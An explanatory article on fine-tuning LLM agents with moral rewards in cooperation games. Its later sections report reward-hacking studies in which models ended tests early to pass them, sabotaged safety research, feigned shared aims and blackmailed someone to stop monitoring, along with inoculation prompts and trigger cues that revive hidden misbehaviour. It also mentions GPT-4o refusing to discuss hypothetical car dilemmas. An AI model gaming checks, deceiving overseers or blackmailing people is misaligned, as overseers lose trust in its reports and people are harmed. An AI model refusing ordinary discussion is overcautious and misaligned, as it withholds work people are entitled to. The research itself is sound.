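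Designers use the reward function during fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing language model so that rewarded replies become more likely. The resulting agent doesn't use the reward function when it makes decisions, so a moral reward affects those decisions only through the tendencies the model learned in fine-tuning. Researchers have to run tests to identify those tendencies.

Many of these tests are small games with known payoffs. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language models in repeated games with a moral context and found that they often failed to act morally when doing so reduced their payoff.

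### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. A typical version has these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 4 for the other |
| You defect | 4 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Defecting earns you 1 more point whatever the other player does. But if both players reason this way, each gets 1 instead of 3.

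When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose your opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying your previous move. Always cooperating earns 3 in every round, while always defecting earns 4 once and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of γ, these are worth 3 / (1 − γ) and 4 + γ / (1 − γ), so even a selfish player should cooperate if it values future rewards enough that γ is above one third.

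### Three rewards for one game

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used the repeated game to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google language model. They wanted an alternative to learning values from people's ratings, which leaves the values implicit. They trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the model changes after each batch of rewards, so that one lucky result can't change the agent drastically.

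They compared three kinds of reward:

- Own payoff: the agent receives the points it wins.
- Duty: the agent incurs a penalty if it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round.
- Total payoff: the agent receives the sum of both players' points.

The table shows these rewards for the payoffs above, with a penalty of 3 for breaking the duty. Each cell lists the reward for cooperating, then the reward for defecting.

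| Reward | The other cooperates now | The other defects now | Favoured act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 | Defect |
| Duty, after the other cooperated | 0 or −3 | 0 or −3 | Cooperate |
| Duty, after the other defected | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0 | Neither |
| Total payoff | 6 or 4 | 4 or 2 | Cooperate |

The total adds up rewards across a group, as the traffic planners did, but on a small scale. It favours cooperating even with a player who always defects, because the 4 points that player wins count as much as the agent's own. The duty leaves the agent free to retaliate but gives it no reason to forgive, so its behaviour after a defection depends on habits it already had or picked up by accident.

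A designer could also subtract the penalty from the agent's own payoff. With these payoffs, any penalty above 1 makes cooperating with a recent cooperator the better move in that round, but larger payoffs would need a larger penalty, as in the litter game.

### What the agents learned

The agent that received its own payoff learned to defect, which is the best move in any single round. The agents with moral rewards learned the behaviour those rewards encouraged. The duty-based reward discouraged defecting against a cooperator, and the reward based on the total payoff encouraged cooperating throughout. Tennant and colleagues also took an agent that had already learned a selfish strategy and continued its training with a moral reward, and it unlearned the strategy. This matters because a developer may not discover a model's undesirable behaviour until after training.

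They then tested the agents on four other games with two players and two actions. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but the utilitarian agent always cooperated. That is correct in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always raises the total by 2. It would be wrong in a game where two players earn 4 each if both "defect" and 1 each if both "cooperate". An agent maximizing the total would defect there if it expected the other player to defect. In the training game, raising the total and always cooperating led to the same actions, so the agent could earn full reward by learning either one.

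Swapping the words for the two actions, or reversing the order of the payoff matrix, also disrupted the learned behaviour. When the prompt left out the payoffs, the agents' choices were closer to random. The reward depended on how an agent's action related to another player's conduct, but the agents had apparently learned to respond partly to particular words and positions. A designer who tested them only with the original labels would not notice this dependence on wording.

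*MoralReason* (2025) raises the related objection that success in the test games is weak evidence that the agent learned a moral framework, because the training was long and the training games were so similar to the test games. It also points out that the reward judged only the final action, which makes it hard to tell how the model reached its decision.

### If everyone did the same

Another way to give an agent moral preferences is to work out what someone with those preferences would do and train the agent on the answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026, first released in 2025). They trained two agents, one self-interested and one partly guided by universalisation, which means judging an action by what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

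They used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. A strategy, x, states whether to cooperate when moving first, whether to cooperate in reply to cooperation, and whether to cooperate in reply to defection. The agent is equally likely to have either role. Its utility is

u = (1 − κ) · Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ) + κ · Σ η(x, x, ζ) · π(ζ)

Here ζ is a way the game could go, π(ζ) is the agent's own payoff from it, and η is the probability of ζ. The first sum uses ŷ, the strategy the agent expects the other player to follow. The second replaces ŷ with x, the agent's own strategy, as if the other player had adopted it too. The moral weight κ is 0 for the self-interested agent and 0.5 for the moral one.

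Suppose that in a game, two cooperators get 55 each, and a player who defects in reply to cooperation gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. An agent that always cooperates when it moves first has to decide how to reply to cooperation. If everyone cooperated in reply, each player would get 55. If everyone defected in reply, players would get 90 in one role and 10 in the other, or 50 on average. Universalisation therefore favours cooperating by 5 points.

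Defecting serves the agent's self-interest because it gains 35 points whenever the agent moves second and the other player has cooperated. Lu and colleagues assumed that 33% of opponents cooperate when they move first, a rate taken from an earlier study of human players' expectations. The average gain from defecting is 0.5 × 0.33 × 35, or about 5.8 points. With equal weights, the moral agent should defect because 5.8 is greater than 5.

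If mutual cooperation yields only 45 points, universalisation itself favours defecting. A player equally likely to be the exploiter or the exploited would average 50 points, and so would want everyone to exploit. The formula calculates what the agent would get if others copied it, but does not separately account for betrayal or for how unequally the points are divided.

### Four hundred worked examples

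Lu and colleagues generated 400 games for each agent, with different payoffs, and calculated the best strategy in each. In four-fifths of the examples, they made sure that this strategy differed from what simple altruism or a dislike of inequality would have led to. Each example contained the game, a step-by-step calculation and the answer, and they fine-tuned the model to reproduce the calculation and the answer. The agent did not learn by trial and error, and the utility function affected it only through the examples.

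They then tested both agents on the same kind of game and on two others. In the trust game, one player can invest points with another, who may return a share or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the other player refuses. The table gives averages over six sets of payoffs for each game. The human figures come from the earlier study by Van Leeuwen and Alger.

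| Choice | People | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates in reply to cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates in reply to defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returns a share in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an offer in the ultimatum game | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

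The clearest change is in the second row. GPT-4o almost always reciprocated cooperation, and the self-interested agent never did. The moral agent stayed much closer to GPT-4o. Its replies differed noticeably only when the payoff for mutual cooperation was 45, where it reciprocated 32% of the time. That drop is consistent with the formula used to produce its training examples. When the payoff was 55, however, the agent reciprocated every time, although by the calculation above it should have defected.

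The agents followed their utility functions less closely in games they had not trained on. A self-interested player in the trust game should keep everything, but the self-interested agent returned a share more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, it never accepted an offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10. Lu and colleagues write that a player with universalising preferences would propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but their moral agent always proposed an equal split and refused about half the offers.

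Lu and colleagues acknowledge some inconsistencies, and suggest that the self-interested agent always cooperated when moving first because their method of selecting examples had favoured games in which cooperating was the right move. They also tried prompting GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral, which changed its average behaviour but did not make it respond sensibly to the payoffs. Training achieved more than prompting, but 400 examples of one game did not give the agents a general grasp of either preference.

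### The same agents in a self-driving car

Lu and colleagues next asked the agents questions from surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues about cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a group of pedestrians. GPT-4o often refused to discuss the dilemmas, so the researchers told all the agents that the questions were hypothetical.

With one passenger and ten pedestrians, both trained agents and the original model always said that the car should swerve to save the pedestrians, as most people in the surveys had. The agents differed more when asked whether they would buy such a car. In this version, the car carried the agent and one companion, and there were 20 pedestrians. Answers are on a scale from 0 to 100.

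| Willingness to buy | People | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that saves the most lives, with a family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| The same car, with a coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Car that protects its passengers, with a family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| The same car, with a coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the self-interested agent's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher stakes, and the moral agent's steady 66 and 67 as a rule that treats everyone alike, but neither interpretation is secure. A self-interested passenger should want the car that protects passengers, yet this agent never wanted it when travelling with family. The published standard deviation for its average of 20 is 40.1, which is what 200 answers would produce if 40 were 100 and 160 were 0, so the agent probably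 gave a strong yes in one run out of five and a firm no in the rest. The moral agent's steady scores may not come from learning to universalise, because the original model had already given 66 and 71 before that training.

Lu and colleagues warn that OpenAI's earlier safety training may have shaped all of these answers. This makes it difficult to attribute good answers to moral questions to the new preferences, since the model might have given them anyway.

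### A price that moves with the prompt

In a final experiment, two copies of an agent set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Both would charge 1.47 if each maximised its own profit in a single round, and 1.93 if they colluded perfectly. One version of the prompt emphasised protecting long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales.

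| Agents | Price under the long-run prompt | Price under the competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The moral agents charged the least, which Lu and colleagues consider consistent with universalising, but the utility formula favours higher prices. If both sellers charge the same price, each earns the most at 1.93, so a seller who asks "what if we both did this?" has a reason to raise its price. Using the paper's demand formula and a moral weight of 0.5, two such sellers would settle at about 1.71. Customers would pay more because the formula universalises only over the sellers and gives no weight to anyone else. The low prices are good for customers but must have another cause, such as associations the word "moral" already had for the model.

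The prompt mattered at least as much as the training. Changing the prompt moved the price by 0.20 to 0.31, while changing the agent moved it by at most 0.20 under either prompt. There were only three runs for each combination, so the exact figures could easily change. But these agents respond to how someone describes the task as well as to the preferences they were trained on.

### When an instruction changes the lesson

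A prompt can also change what an agent learns during training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured. For example, a program that writes code might end the tests before they can fail.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with loopholes, and hinted at the loopholes in the prompt. The models learned to exploit them and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. This spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. When the training prompt described the exploits as acceptable, the models still used them, but the misbehaviour no longer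 spread. This technique, called inoculation prompting, prevented the spread more reliably than the other remedies the researchers tried.

The loophole and the reward were the same with or without the description. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a formal account of why the result differs. Let π₀(y | x, C) be the probability that the model gives reply y to task x in context C before training. Adding an instruction that requests a behaviour changes the context from C₀ to Cₛ and makes the behaviour more likely by

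A = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

Suppose a model exploits a loophole 1% of the time by default and 50% of the time when the prompt permits it, and that exploiting it always earns a higher reward. Raising the probability to 100% requires training to increase its natural logarithm by 4.6 without the permission, but by only 0.7 with it, because the permission accounts for the other 3.9. Training with the permission therefore puts less pressure on the model to become one that cheats by default.

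Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training gave better protection when used during training, which fits this account. But according to Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to training under any fixed prompt. The model may partly learn to misbehave when it sees that prompt, whatever the prompt means.

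### Attempts to repeat the result

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect, so that a model could pass only by exploiting a loophole. Five training runs used an ordinary prompt, and others added a statement such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The researchers then checked whether the models would misbehave in other settings, such as by blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague for a financial violation.

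The models that had learned to cheat under the ordinary prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for overall misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The inoculated models also cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether the same idea would work if the model learned it earlier. Before the coding tasks, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and being a bad agent. In a separate test, models trained on documents that linked reward hacking to particular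 ethical stances did adopt those stances after learning to cheat, which suggests that creating a new association is easier than overriding an old one.

Other attempts have had mixed results. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues (2026) ran a separate replication and measured no benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested. Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a clearer success with two smaller Qwen models. Both exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included an extra sentence, and almost never once the researchers removed that sentence.

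### Behaviour that waits for a cue

The Qwen result could also worry a developer, since it shows that anyone who supplies the sentence can still bring out the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated models against bad training examples, including insecure code and obvious lies. The models then passed the standard tests, but prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt brought the broad misbehaviour back, even when those prompts were harmless or had the opposite meaning.

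Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning. When they trained a model on its own answers or included written reasoning, the problem shrank but did not disappear. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports more encouraging results for reinforcement learning. Adding a set of instructions to every test prompt sharply increased misalignment in models without protection but barely changed it in those trained with inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help explain which cues work. In two sizes of Qwen model, a prompt was more likely to revive a suppressed behaviour if it put the model into an internal state like the one it had during training. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor.

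Africa and Holmes try to prevent users from entering the cue that triggers the bad behaviour. They invent a new token, teach the model to associate it with that behaviour, use it as the inoculation prompt, and delete it before release. In one test, on models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, the English inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after a standard form of inoculation and 0.1% of the time after theirs. The approach failed for sycophancy and harassment, and for some models an attacker with access to the model's internal numbers could find other text that revived much of the behaviour. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

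Despite these limits, Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup measure, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes.

This means that a moral reward function doesn't fully specify the training. An agent rewarded for defecting in a game might learn "defect in this game", "defect when the prompt looks like this" or "I am the kind of agent that exploits people", and it would earn the same points in each case. None of these inoculation experiments used a moral reward, so we don't know whether a prompt that presents defection as a legitimate move in a game would keep selfishness from spreading to other tasks.

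### From two choices to open-ended work

A cooperation game settles most of the moral questions before the agent acts, because it specifies the two possible acts, their payoffs for each player, and what the other player did last time. Suppose instead that a language model negotiates with a supplier on behalf of a company, and the supplier ships an urgent order early as a favour. The model could then pay promptly, pay on the last day the contract allows, or use the supplier's goodwill to ask for a lower price. To apply the duty from the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to decide whether shipping early counts as cooperating and whether paying on the last day counts as defecting, which is harder than writing down the penalty of 3.

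The agent can also mislead the supplier, ignore a message or promise something it has no authority to promise. The game offers none of these options, so a high rate of cooperation there doesn't measure how often the agent would take them. An email also lacks the labels used in the games, where swapping two of them was enough to disturb what the agents had learned.

Lu and colleagues say their method suits settings that a designer can describe with a well-structured utility function and that resemble the training environment. Of their tests, pricing was the closest to real work, and it met the first condition because profit is a number. Even so, the moral agents behaved in a way there that their utility function does not explain.

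On the other hand, the reward-hacking studies show that narrow training can have wide effects. After learning to cheat on 103 programming problems, Llama became more willing to blackmail people. Training on a simple game could conceivably have wide benefits too, if the model connects cooperating in the game with being considerate in general. The invented documents are a reason for caution, because they improved what the model said about itself but made its later behaviour worse. To test whether a moral reward has a wider effect, researchers would have to give the agent tasks like the supplier negotiation, without naming the acts or their payoffs, and observe what it does.
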